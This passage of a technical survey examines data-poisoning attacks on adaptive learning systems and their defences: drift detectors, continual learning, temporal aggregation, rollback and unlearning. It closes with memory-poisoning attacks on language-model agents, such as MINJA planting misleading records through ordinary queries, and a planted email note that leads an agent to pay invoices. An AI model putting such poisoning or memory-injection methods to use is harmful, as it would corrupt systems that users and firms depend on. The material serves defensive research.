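With 100 tasks and ε at 5%, the threshold is about 63σ. It is so high because the proof allows for almost any noise distribution and covers all the tasks together. If the designer knew the noise was normally distributed, a threshold of about 4.9σ would give the same protection against false alarms. The paper also gives a tighter threshold for noise that rarely produces extreme values.

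The threshold grows with the square root of T, but when the model averages all tasks, each one has a weight of only about 1/T. K poisoned tasks just below the threshold can therefore shift the model by an amount proportional to K/√T. The squared error is of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon T}$$

in units of the noise variance. With ten poisoned tasks among 10,000 and ε at 5%, this is 0.2. With ten among 100 it is 20, which is worse than learning from one genuine task and ignoring the rest. The error vanishes in the long run only if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the square root of T. A constant fraction, however small, is too many for this bound.

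The test results were much better than the bound for ten attacks among 100 tasks suggests. The researchers divided two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks in each. On CIFAR-100 they trained one layer on top of a network already trained on other images, and on CIFAR-10 they trained a whole network from scratch. The rolling-mean rule caught every attack on both. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, and accuracy alone had given no clear sign that anything was wrong.

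The guarantee assumes that one true model fits every task and that the attacker changes only labels, so it mostly rules out genuine change. If the correct answer never changes, any lasting shift must be an error. All the genuine tasks in the tests also came from a fixed collection of photographs, so the tests show that the score can detect poison in a fairly stable stream, but not whether it could distinguish poison from a real change of the same size.

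### False changes in a data stream

Many systems adapt only when a drift detector signals a change. An attacker can exploit this by supplying data that simulate drift (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*). A changing threshold like the one Lu and colleagues use affects how readily such a detector responds, but it doesn't distinguish drift caused by an attacker from genuine change.

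Poisoning attacks can be instance-based or concept-based. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts unrelated corrupted items, such as messages with the wrong label. These do not usually make the system detect a change that has not happened, but they can make it respond too slowly or too strongly to a real one. In a concept-based attack, the false items agree with one another and look like a new pattern, so filters that search for isolated outliers will miss them. The system may then replace a good model with one trained on the attacker's pattern. If the attack coincides with a real change, the contradictory evidence may keep the system from adapting.

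Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the items it receives. Its score for an item is the reconstruction error:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde x_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde y_k)^2}$$

The first sum compares the item's features with their reconstructions. The second does the same for the label, with y<sub>k</sub> equal to 1 for the item's own class and 0 for the others. The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 items and calculates the error's trend over a sliding window. A statistical test then checks whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

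Nothing described so far separates real drift from false drift, so the researchers add two safeguards to the network's training. One reduces the influence of items with extreme losses. The other contains a model of noise and switches off inputs that seem corrupted. Both are meant to keep the detector's picture of normal data accurate during an attack.

The experiments used six artificial data streams and six real ones, each with 1 million to 9.6 million items. To simulate instance-based poisoning, the researchers gave 5% to 25% of the items a random wrong label. To simulate concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. They compared their detector with five others, all paired with the same kind of classifier, and also tested it when only 5% to 30% of items had labels.

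The table gives the average published robustness score over the 12 streams. The comparison is with the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test Drift Detector, the best of the other five detectors.

| Type of poisoning | Items with labels | New detector | Wilcoxon detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Separate items | 5% to 30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| False concepts | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| False concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

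The new detector scored highest on every stream in all four conditions. Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the share of performance lost to poisoning but treat higher values as better, so the scores are more useful for ranking the detectors than for measuring the damage.

Even 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 items, or 2.5% of the smallest streams, but the false concepts eventually pushed performance below random guessing with each of the five older detectors. A false alarm makes the system throw away a working model, so the errors presumably continued long after the false items had passed.

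Without its two safeguards, a limit on extreme losses and a noise model, the new detector did only slightly better than the older ones. The limit helped more against separate items, and the noise model helped more against false concepts. On a stream of network-intrusion data with false concepts, the detector scored 0.26 with neither safeguard, 0.53 with the limit, 0.62 with the noise model, and 0.72 with both.

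The researchers assume that real drift becomes increasingly common as the stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. Their experiments fit that assumption, since each false concept ended after 250 items. But the boiling frog attacks on network traffic lasted for weeks, and an attacker who could maintain a false concept for as long as a real one would remove the difference the detector relies on.

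### What one poisoned task can do

An attacker may also gain a lot from a single brief attack. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that buys training data from several suppliers, one of whom is malicious. The attacker controls one task and knows nothing about the other tasks or the model. They leave all the labels correct and apply a standard image distortion, such as blur.

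In the uniform version, the attacker distorts every image in the task. In the bait version, the attacker distorts only the images in half of the classes, so the model can use the distortion to tell those classes from the others and learns less about what the images show.

The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and poisoned the third. They compared ordinary training on all the data at once with Learning without Forgetting, a continual-learning method that tries to preserve the model's earlier outputs. The table shows the final accuracy on undistorted test images:

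| Training | Poison | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All data at once | Bait | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| One task at a time | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| One task at a time | Uniform | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| One task at a time | Bait | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

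When the model learned from all the data at once, the bait attack affected only the poisoned classes. When it learned one task at a time, it also forgot more of the earlier tasks (lower stability) and learned the later ones less well (lower plasticity). The bait attack did more damage than the uniform attack, although it distorted half as many images.

The pattern varies between methods. With elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, the bait cut accuracy on earlier tasks from 11.6% to 3.7% and left later tasks almost unchanged. Strengthening the penalty on change did not solve the problem. In tests with Learning without Forgetting, a tenfold increase reduced the relative drop on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 but raised it on earlier ones from 3.1 to 7.1.

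The attacker needs to control most of the task. On CIFAR-100, distorting every image in half of a task's classes meant poisoning 5% of all the training data. Distorting only 80% of those images, or 4% of the data, was much less effective. This suggests that mixing data from several suppliers within each task would weaken the attack, because the model would also see undistorted images of the same classes.

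To detect a poisoned task, the system measures how much training on it changes the network. It runs the task's data through the network before and after training and records how far the average activity of each layer moves. It then adds up these movements from layer to layer and expresses how steeply the total rises as an angle. The designer sets the threshold using an early task that they assume is clean, for example by taking the largest angle over several training runs. If a later task's angle exceeds the threshold, the system skips that task and restores the model it saved beforehand.

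Pawlak and colleagues tested this on a collection of tasks of which 8% were poisoned. The method caught 80% of uniform attacks and 60% of bait attacks, with an overall accuracy of 92.3% and 86.2% respectively. A system that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time. Per 100 tasks, the figures imply the following:

| Attack | Poisoned tasks caught | Poisoned tasks missed | Clean tasks refused |
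|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Bait | 4.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 |

About half of the alarms for uniform attacks, and more than two-thirds of those for bait attacks, were therefore false. Acting on the alarms can still be worthwhile if one poisoned task does as much harm as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the system would skip a lot of genuine data.

The clean tasks in this test were sets of ordinary photographs. A genuine task that required a large adjustment would also produce a steep angle. Suppose a company switches to cameras that produce blurred pictures. Training images from the new cameras could be identical to the attacker's, but they would be genuine data because the system will have to recognise blurred pictures from then on. The attacker's images are misleading because the system will still receive sharp pictures. The two cases differ in the pictures the system will receive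 later, and the training images contain no information about those.

### Using a drift detector to choose what people check

A drift detector can also pass unusual items to people. Yang and colleagues examined this arrangement for malware. A classifier labels new programs as harmful or benign, while a drift detector picks out the 500 least like the training data. Analysts inspect those 500, which were about 8% of the new programs in one data set and about 12% in the other, and block any malware they find. A malicious program gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and the detector doesn't pick it out.

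In the poisoning tests, the attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs and uploaded them to platforms where anyone can contribute samples for security companies. The attacker could not give files false labels, so the company trained on these programs with their correct label, benign. Later, the attacker added the same pattern to malware. The attacker knew 10% of the company's original training data and used it to build substitute models to prepare the attack on.

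In results averaged over 30 runs, adding more poisoned programs beyond a certain point sometimes made the attack less successful. This happens because of how CADE, one of the drift detectors, represents programs. It compresses each program into a few numbers (eight in the tested version) and learns to reconstruct the original from them. It is also trained to place programs of the same class close together, and its score measures a program's distance from the class centre.

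When the training data contains many poisoned programs, CADE has to keep them distinct enough to reconstruct each one. The area around the centre of the benign class becomes too crowded for this, so CADE places programs with the hidden pattern further out. Malware with that pattern then also lands further from the centre, so it looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst. The effect was clearest on the Android data set, whose programs have 16,978 features. A second detector, Transcendent, gave similar results when it used the same compressed representation.

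What a detector catches depends on how it defines unusual. The second detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program lies from the boundary between the classes. A program that is far from all known benign programs can also be far from the boundary, on the benign side, so CADE would flag it and Transcendent would not. In tests where the attacker changed the malware but not the training data, large changes often worked less well against CADE, while some of them worked well against Transcendent.

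An attacker can avoid the crowding effect by using fewer poisoned programs, so the effect offers little protection by itself. The arrangement is still useful because it uses the drift score only to choose which programs analysts examine. The analysts then judge whether a program is malicious, and they can use information that the score does not contain.

### Evidence from outside the data stream

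If an attacker can reproduce a genuine change exactly, the stream fits both explanations equally well. Other evidence may not. In terms of odds, and provided that the outside evidence is independent of the stream,

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{attack})}\times L_{\text{stream}}\times L_{\text{outside}}$$

Each L is the likelihood of the evidence under a genuine change divided by its likelihood under an attack. If an attack perfectly imitates a genuine change, L<sub>stream</sub> equals 1, so only the outside evidence can change the odds.

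An operator can check a suspicious change against a source that the same attacker would find hard to corrupt. Suppose the building firm sees "tender" appear in more and more reported spam, and two unrelated firms see the same increase. If a real spam campaign had an 80% chance of reaching each of the other firms, and a rival poisoning the first firm's filter had a 10% chance of also corrupting each of theirs, the likelihood ratio in favour of a real campaign is 0.64/0.01, or 64. If the two firms use the same reporting service, an attacker who corrupts one corrupts both, and the ratio falls to 0.64/0.1, or 6.4. The same problem arises with sensors from a common supplier.

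Other sources are less helpful when a change is local. If the building firm has just started bidding for public contracts, only its mail will change. A rule that requires confirmation from elsewhere would delay learning this kind of change. But the firm has other records of the change, such as the bids it has submitted, which an outside attacker cannot easily alter.

Provenance, the record of where each item came from and who handled it, can show whether a change is as widespread as it seems. A thousand reports from a thousand long-standing users are better evidence than a thousand from ten accounts opened this week, even if the messages are identical. The company that buys image data could use provenance to see that every distorted picture came from one supplier, then ask another supplier for pictures of the same classes. But provenance does not establish that an item is true, since an honest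 supplier may have poor equipment and an attacker may use someone else's account. The platforms in the malware study accept uploads from anyone, so the platform a file came from is weak evidence of who made it.

Trusted labels are the most direct evidence when the poison consists of false labels. Suppose staff check ten items chosen at random from the disputed data. If the change is genuine, 5% of the labels are wrong by accident, and if it is an attack, half are wrong. The system refuses the change when at least three of the ten labels are wrong. It then refuses a genuine change about 1.2% of the time and accepts an attack about 5.5% of the time. Without outside evidence, these two error rates would add up to 100%.

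The labels must come from someone the attacker cannot influence. A user's click on "Not Spam" does not qualify, because the attacker can click it too. The items to be labelled should also be chosen at random, because if staff check only the most unusual ones, an attacker can put false labels on ordinary-looking ones. Korycki and Krawczyk describe another problem. When a system asks experts to label whatever seems most informative, items from a false concept can seem informative and use up the experts' time, even if the experts recognise them as false.

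Checking labels does not expose the distorted images or the harmless programs with a hidden pattern, because their labels are already correct. Testing the model on pictures the company has collected itself can help reveal the image attack. The usual practice of setting aside part of each new task for testing fails here because the attacker has distorted that part too. In the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, the poisoned model scored reasonably well on such distorted data but much worse on clean test images. Even a trusted test set would miss the attack in the malware study, because the set does not contain the hidden pattern and the model behaves normally without it.

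The test pictures also have to be recent. If the company has really changed its cameras, new pictures from its own premises will be blurred, and a model that has learned from blurred images will do well on them. If a supplier has distorted the data instead, the company's own pictures will still be sharp, and the model will do badly on them. A test set from before the change contains only sharp pictures, so the model would do badly on it in both cases.

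## Holding data back, reviewing them and undoing updates

Outside evidence takes time to collect, and people can examine only a small part of the incoming data. A system can therefore postpone its decision on some items, or accept an item now and remove its effect later if the item turns out to be corrupted.

### Two thresholds and a review budget

The two-threshold rule accepts items that score below a lower threshold, rejects those above an upper one, and holds the rest for review. SpamAssassin also uses two limits, but it never goes back to the messages that score between them.

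In the cost rule's earlier example, 1% of 10,000 items a day are corrupted, a false acceptance does as much harm as 50 false rejections, and the best single threshold is 1.73. Suppose staff can review 200 items a day and always judge them correctly. Their time is best spent on items that score near 1.73, where the system's decision is most doubtful. The range of scores sent for review should widen from there until it holds 200 items a day, and a review should prevent as much expected harm at one end of the range as at the other.

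| Reviews a day | Middle band | Genuine refused | Corrupted accepted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 416 | 10.2 | 920 |
| 200 | 1.72 to 1.99 | 231 | 10.0 | 730 |
| 500 | 1.63 to 2.69 | 35 | 8.5 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1.31 to 3.34 | 4 | 4.6 | 230 |

The review band extends mostly upwards. Even at a score of 1.99, about 96% of items are genuine, so reviewing one will probably recover useful data. Below 1.73, the chance that an item is corrupted falls quickly, and so does the value of checking it. In 200 reviews, staff see about 192 genuine items and 6 corrupted ones, so reviewing mainly reduces false rejections.

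An attacker who knows the rule will keep every item just under the lower threshold. With 200 reviews that threshold hardly moves, but with 1,000 it drops to 1.31. In the earlier example, 1.31 was also the best single threshold against such an attacker, but it rejected 9% of the genuine data. Here the reviewers recover nearly all of that data.

The number of items in the band can change suddenly. If drift raises genuine scores by one standard deviation, about 745 items a day land between 1.72 and 1.99, and the queue grows by 545 a day. An attacker can also fill the queue on purpose. The designer has to decide what happens to items that nobody reviews. If the system accepts them after a week, an attacker can get poisoned data accepted by flooding the queue, but if it refuses them, the same attack keeps the system from learning genuine changes.

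Reviewers should also check some accepted items at random, but this finds corrupted items slowly. At the single threshold, about one accepted item in 950 is corrupted, so 50 random checks a day would find one roughly every 19 days. The malware analysts who inspected the 500 strangest programs did not randomly check the rest.

### What a delay buys

Holding an item helps only if new evidence arrives in the meantime. Suppose each corrupted item has a 20% chance per day of being exposed, for example by a complaint. After three days, about half are still undetected, and after a week about a fifth. Most detections therefore happen in the first few days, while each extra day of holding makes the system's knowledge a day older.

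Holding data back does more harm the faster the world changes. A filter can learn a company's new product names a week late with little harm, but a phishing campaign that changes by the hour will be over before the filter learns from it. Holding only doubtful items reduces the average delay, but these items are often the first examples of a real change. The same problem arises when a language-model agent quarantines new memories.

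### Measuring an attack in time

Most guarantees against data poisoning assume a limit on how much data the attacker can supply. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that this assumption is often unrealistic, because someone who can post one false page can usually post a thousand. They assume limits on the attack's timing instead. Each item has a birth date, such as the day a website published it, which they assume the attacker cannot backdate.

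If t<sub>first</sub> and t<sub>last</sub> are the dates of the earliest and latest poisoned items, and data collection ends at t<sub>end</sub>, then

$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1,\qquad \text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

If data are collected until December, an attack that runs from March to May has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three. Genuine items that the attacker removes also count as poisoned.

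Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one classifier per period on the data from the last n periods. The latest k classifiers then vote on each prediction. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the last τ classifiers, however many items it contains. If 24 monthly classifiers all agree, an attack that began 11 months ago can have affected at most 11 of them. The other 13 are a majority, so the attack cannot have changed the result.

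The number of months each classifier trains on, n, also affects how long an attack must last, because a poisoned month affects every classifier that trains on it. An attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 classifiers. To affect a majority of 24 classifiers, an attack must last 13 months if each classifier trains on one month of data, but only two months if each trains on 12.

Wang and Feizi tested this by having classifiers sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 news categories. When 24 classifiers voted, each trained on one month of data, the system could guarantee its predictions for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limits on duration are lower because that guarantee must also cover attacks that ended long ago. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54% that a single classifier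 reached with the latest month of data.

Drift was strong in some categories. On world news, a classifier trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, while one trained on the latest 12 months was right only 26% of the time. On travel, the 12-month classifier did better, with 62% against 52%.

The guarantee directly limits how quickly the system can adapt. If a year of poisoned data cannot overturn the vote, the vote also takes about a year to reflect an abrupt genuine change, unless the older classifiers already handle it. The small loss of average accuracy on headlines doesn't show how well the method would handle such a change.

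An investigator can also apply this calculation after a suspicious prediction, using the votes to work out how early an attack must have begun, and how long it must have lasted, to have changed the result.

### Harmless-looking updates that prepare for later damage

A common alternative to holding data back is to learn from it immediately and monitor the model's accuracy. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, by Pang, Yang and colleagues, describes an attack designed against this monitoring. The attacker first makes many small changes that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model unusually sensitive to a particular later update, then supplies that update in a trigger batch.

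The researchers simulated distributed training on CIFAR-10, starting from a model trained only on clean pictures. Without preparatory updates, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After 1,000 preparatory updates, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one more update, on a clean trigger batch, reduced it to 27.66%.

The preparation changes how the model will respond to its next update, while accuracy measures only how it performs now. Two models that make the same number of errors today can react very differently to the same data tomorrow, so an alarm triggered by falling accuracy goes off after the damage is done.

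The attacker in these simulations is powerful because it has access to the model's state and can adapt to it at each step. The damage was smaller in the online-learning tests in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), where the attacker could make only slight changes to incoming pictures. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 12 percentage points after the trigger, and by about 2 to 6 when the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch.

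In the distributed tests, lowering the clipping limit on each update from 10 to 0.1 raised final accuracy from 27.66% to 80.98% at the same attack setting, but clipping also slowed ordinary learning.

Another safeguard would be to apply each update to a copy of the model and test the copy before using it. This would catch the sudden drop, but it would also make the clean trigger batch appear corrupted. Refusing that batch would leave the prepared model in place, and another batch might set off the same collapse.

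Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for the preparation itself by using an older copy of the model. Their score measures how much the current and older models disagree about the same item:

$$s(x)=\mathbb{D}\big(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\,f(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

Here f gives the model's predicted probabilities, θ<sub>t−k</sub> is the copy from k rounds earlier, and D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The attacker tunes the poison to the current model, so it affects an older copy differently. On CIFAR-10, the current model's outputs alone hardly separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, but comparing its outputs with those of a copy from 20 training passes earlier worked much better.

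The age of the older copy also affected the score more for poison than for pictures from an unrelated data set of house numbers. This suggests the score could help tell poison from unfamiliar data, but house numbers are a weak stand-in for concept drift. If the model has correctly learned a change since the older copy was saved, the two models will disagree about genuine items too. An attacker who knows which copy the defender uses could try to fool both models.

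### How far to roll back

Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier copy. Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm stop and the check by Pawlak and colleagues both do this, and both assume that the last saved copy is safe. If an attack has gone unnoticed for weeks, recent copies are poisoned too.

The system doesn't need to keep every old copy. If it keeps copies whose ages roughly double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 days, about ten of them cover a year. Restoring is less precise, though, because the older copies are further apart. If the attack began 20 days ago and the nearest older copy is from 32 days ago, restoring it also loses the 12 days of clean learning before the attack.

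Often nobody knows when the attack began. If its effects show up on trusted test data, investigators can look for the start by testing the middle copy, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on, which takes eight tests for 256 daily copies. This search fails against accumulative poisoning because the prepared models still score well. Investigators could instead apply the trigger batch to each old copy and look for a collapse in accuracy, but this can also miss the start of the attack. In one set of tests by Pang and colleagues, accuracy after a clean trigger was 84% following 50 preparatory updates and 42% following 500. A copy that stays accurate after the trigger may therefore already contain poison, so going back further is safer.

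The best distance depends on the cost of lost learning. Suppose the attack began an average of ten days ago, with the probability of each earlier start date falling exponentially. After a rollback of d days, the chance that some poison remains is e<sup>−d/10</sup>. If remaining poison would do 1,000 units of harm and each lost day of learning costs 5, another day is worthwhile as long as

$$1000\times\frac{e^{-d/10}}{10}>5$$

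This gives a rollback of 30 days and leaves a 5% chance that poison remains. If the system has stored its past data and can relearn the clean part, each day rolled back might mean a loss of only 1 unit. It should then go back 46 days, which reduces the remaining risk to 1%. Storing raw data therefore justifies a deeper rollback, provided the system can detect the poison when it relearns the data.

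### Removing only the harmful data

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data while keeping everything else the model has learned. Retraining from scratch without those data does this exactly, but it can take a lot of computation, so most methods adjust the existing model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one the exact list of poisoned items and up to 10% of the original training effort. No method removed every type of poison from both image and text models.

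General damage to accuracy was the easiest to repair. Accuracy was 69.6% with 2.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Continued training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular items. Gradient ascent, which reverses the learning step on the poisoned items, reduced accuracy in the general-damage test to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

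The researchers offer two explanations, which they support with tests on simpler models. Poisoned data move a model further than the same amount of ordinary data, so a short repair can't fully undo the shift. They also move the model in directions that clean data barely affect, so training on clean data does little to reverse that movement.

Investigators rarely find all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data and found that even full retraining failed when they had identified and removed 80% of the manipulated items. The remaining 20% was enough to reproduce the fault in the new model. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point about backdoors.

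Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poisoned data, removed a backdoor when Goel's group had identified only 10% of the poisoned items. Unlike retraining, it can generalise from a sample of the attack. But it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely when the attack swapped labels between two classes.

More recent results are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poisoned data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text, with safeguards against the kind of collapse seen on CIFAR-10. It uses very small steps, tests the model on a clean validation set every ten steps, and restores the previous copy of the model if the score drops below 95% of its original value.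 Removing about 1,000 detected items takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, repair a model without its original training data. They build a small set of examples with the suspected kind of corruption and train the damaged model on it briefly, which makes the fault worse. The change in the parameters shows roughly which direction the corruption lies in, and they move the model the opposite way:

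$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\theta)$$

For a backdoor, they choose the smallest α that reduces the attack's success to 1% or less on their own examples. They report that this nearly eliminates backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The method would suit an adaptive system that has discarded its old data, but someone must first work out what the attacker's pattern looks like.

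Attackers can also exploit the process of removing data. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data designed to make approximate removal so inaccurate that the system has to retrain, so it no longer saves time. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds items that have almost no combined effect and later asks for some of them to be deleted, and the rest then take effect. A system should therefore test a deletion as carefully as it tests new data.

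### When reversal justifies a looser threshold

The cost rule can include reversal through C<sub>a</sub>, the harm from accepting a corrupted item. If an accepted item does h units of harm a day, staff detect it after D days, and the repair costs R, then

$$C_a=hD+R$$

Suppose an item does 50 units of harm if nobody removes it. With h = 2, detection after three days and repair that adds 4 units, the harm falls to 10. The best single threshold then rises from 1.73 to 2.26, and the system refuses 1.2% of genuine data instead of 4%. Total harm is about 350 a day at the new threshold, compared with about 520 if it had stayed at 1.73.

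If detection takes 23 days, C<sub>a</sub> is back at 50 and the looser threshold is no longer justified. Undetected poison also lowers the best threshold. If one corrupted item in ten is never detected and does the full 50 units of harm, the average C<sub>a</sub> rises from 10 to 14 and the best threshold drops to 2.15. The figure for repair must include the genuine learning lost in a rollback, and it should reflect the mixed results of unlearning.

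Wang and Feizi suggest combining quick reversal with defences that slow attacks down. An attacker who needs a year to change a prediction gains very little if the change is undone within a day. The combination works best when the harm builds up gradually.

Restoring the model doesn't undo what it did while it was poisoned. In Hu and Duan's proof, only undetected attacks add to the model's final error, because rollback discards the others. For the building firm, an invitation to tender that went to the spam folder may have expired by the time someone restores the filter. An intrusion detector that accepts one exploit may immediately give the attacker control of the server. In such cases nearly all of C<sub>a</sub> arises before anyone can react, so the threshold should be almost as strict as if the update were permanent.

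## Language-model agents that write to their own memory

Many language-model agents learn by storing text rather than by changing the model's parameters, so restoring old parameters does not undo this learning. The agent reads a conversation, web page or file, extracts what seems useful and writes it to a memory that outlasts the session. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the stored entries most similar to it and adds them to the model's input.

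Most systems judge likeness by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If **q** is the embedding of the question and **m** that of a stored entry, their cosine similarity is

$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf m}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf m\rVert}$$

and the agent reads the k entries with the highest values, often between 3 and 15.

Suppose the building firm has an assistant that reads its email. Someone outside the firm writes that invoices from Oakley Timber no longer need approval, and the assistant stores this as a note. Three months later an Oakley invoice arrives, and the assistant retrieves the note and pays. By then the note may no longer show that it came from an outside email rather than from the firm's owner. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how agents lose this information when they summarise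 what they have read.

### A threshold at writing and another at retrieval

The designer can test an entry when the agent stores it and again when the agent is about to use it. When the entry is stored, the system can check its source and wording, but not which question will retrieve it or what else the agent will read with it. One entry might say that the firm pays approved suppliers automatically, and another that Oakley Timber is an approved supplier. Each looks harmless alone, but together they lead the agent to release a payment. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) finds that checks made when entries are stored admit entries of this kind, as well as entries that do harm only when a particular trigger appears.

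A system that screens entries at retrieval can use the question, the competing entries and the action the agent is about to take. Wrongly rejecting an entry also does less harm at retrieval than at writing, because the entry stays in memory and can be accepted next time, whereas an entry rejected at writing is lost unless the system quarantines it.

Two checks work best when they use different evidence. If each blocks 80% of poisoned entries and 5% of genuine ones, and their errors are independent, together they block 96% of poisoned entries and almost 10% of genuine ones. If both score the wording, an entry phrased to pass the first will probably pass the second too.

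Some attacks work through the timing or order of events rather than the content of any single entry, so a check that scores entries one by one can't detect them. *MemForm* (2026) shows that timing can determine which events a limited memory keeps, or the order in which the agent merges them into a summary. Attacks that changed the order succeeded in 56.8% of 209 test cases.

### How well planted records work

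In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user with no special access to an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker words questions so that the agent itself writes misleading records, such as records linking a patient to someone else's data. When another user later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and follows them.

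| Task | Model | Attempts that planted a misleading record | Later questions on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

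On average, 98.2% of the attempts planted a record, and 76.8% of the later questions produced the result the attacker wanted. Performance on unrelated questions fell by 10 percentage points in the multiple-choice task but hardly changed in the hospital and shopping tasks, where an operator watching overall accuracy would have noticed little.

The hospital and multiple-choice agents stored every record, so they had no threshold for what entered memory. The shopping agent stored a record only if the purchase had gone as the user wanted. This filter did not help, presumably because the attacker, as the user, judged their own records.

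### Whether a fuller memory protects the agent

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA's success rates reflect idealised conditions, in which the memory contains few genuine records. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

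The Llama agent stored almost all the poisoned records but did not act on them when it retrieved only three records per question. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded 27% of the time, and against GPT-4o-mini it succeeded 38% of the time. The number of records an agent retrieves works as a kind of threshold, since a poisoned record ranked eighth has no effect if the agent reads only the top three.

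Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. The total may matter less than they suggest, because only records that resemble the question compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval. Dong and colleagues had already mixed their attacks with genuine questions, none of them about the targeted patient or product. When they raised the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III, but only from 96% to 89% on eICU, and it stayed near 98% on the shopping task. Dong's attacker also sent 15 questions per target, while Sunil's sent two or four. A patient with a long, accurate history in memory is probably well protected, much more so than a new patient.

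### Trust scores that are too strict or too loose

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives each new entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only entries that score high enough. A language model first judges the agent's output, and the system then checks for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's data to another. It also compares the answer with the correct one in the data set, which a deployed system could not usually do.

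They ran 101 poisoned questions against the system twice, each time with one model as both the agent and the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 entries the system considered had a trust score above 0.4. It refused them all, including genuine ones, which kept out the poison but left the memory empty.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the system evaluated 151 entries, rejected 69 and stored 82, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 stored entries had a trust score of exactly 1.0 and no rejected entry scored above 0.4, so moving the threshold anywhere between those values would not have changed which entries were stored. The second check, at retrieval, reused the same scores and would have let all 54 poisoned entries through.

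In the second run the score itself failed, although the paper presents this as a problem of calibrating the threshold. A model that an attacker has persuaded to write a false record is unreliable at scoring that record. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such claims against a database that the agent cannot change. They don't report how many of the 69 refused entries were genuine, so the run's false-rejection rate is unknown.

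### Checking for suspicious wording

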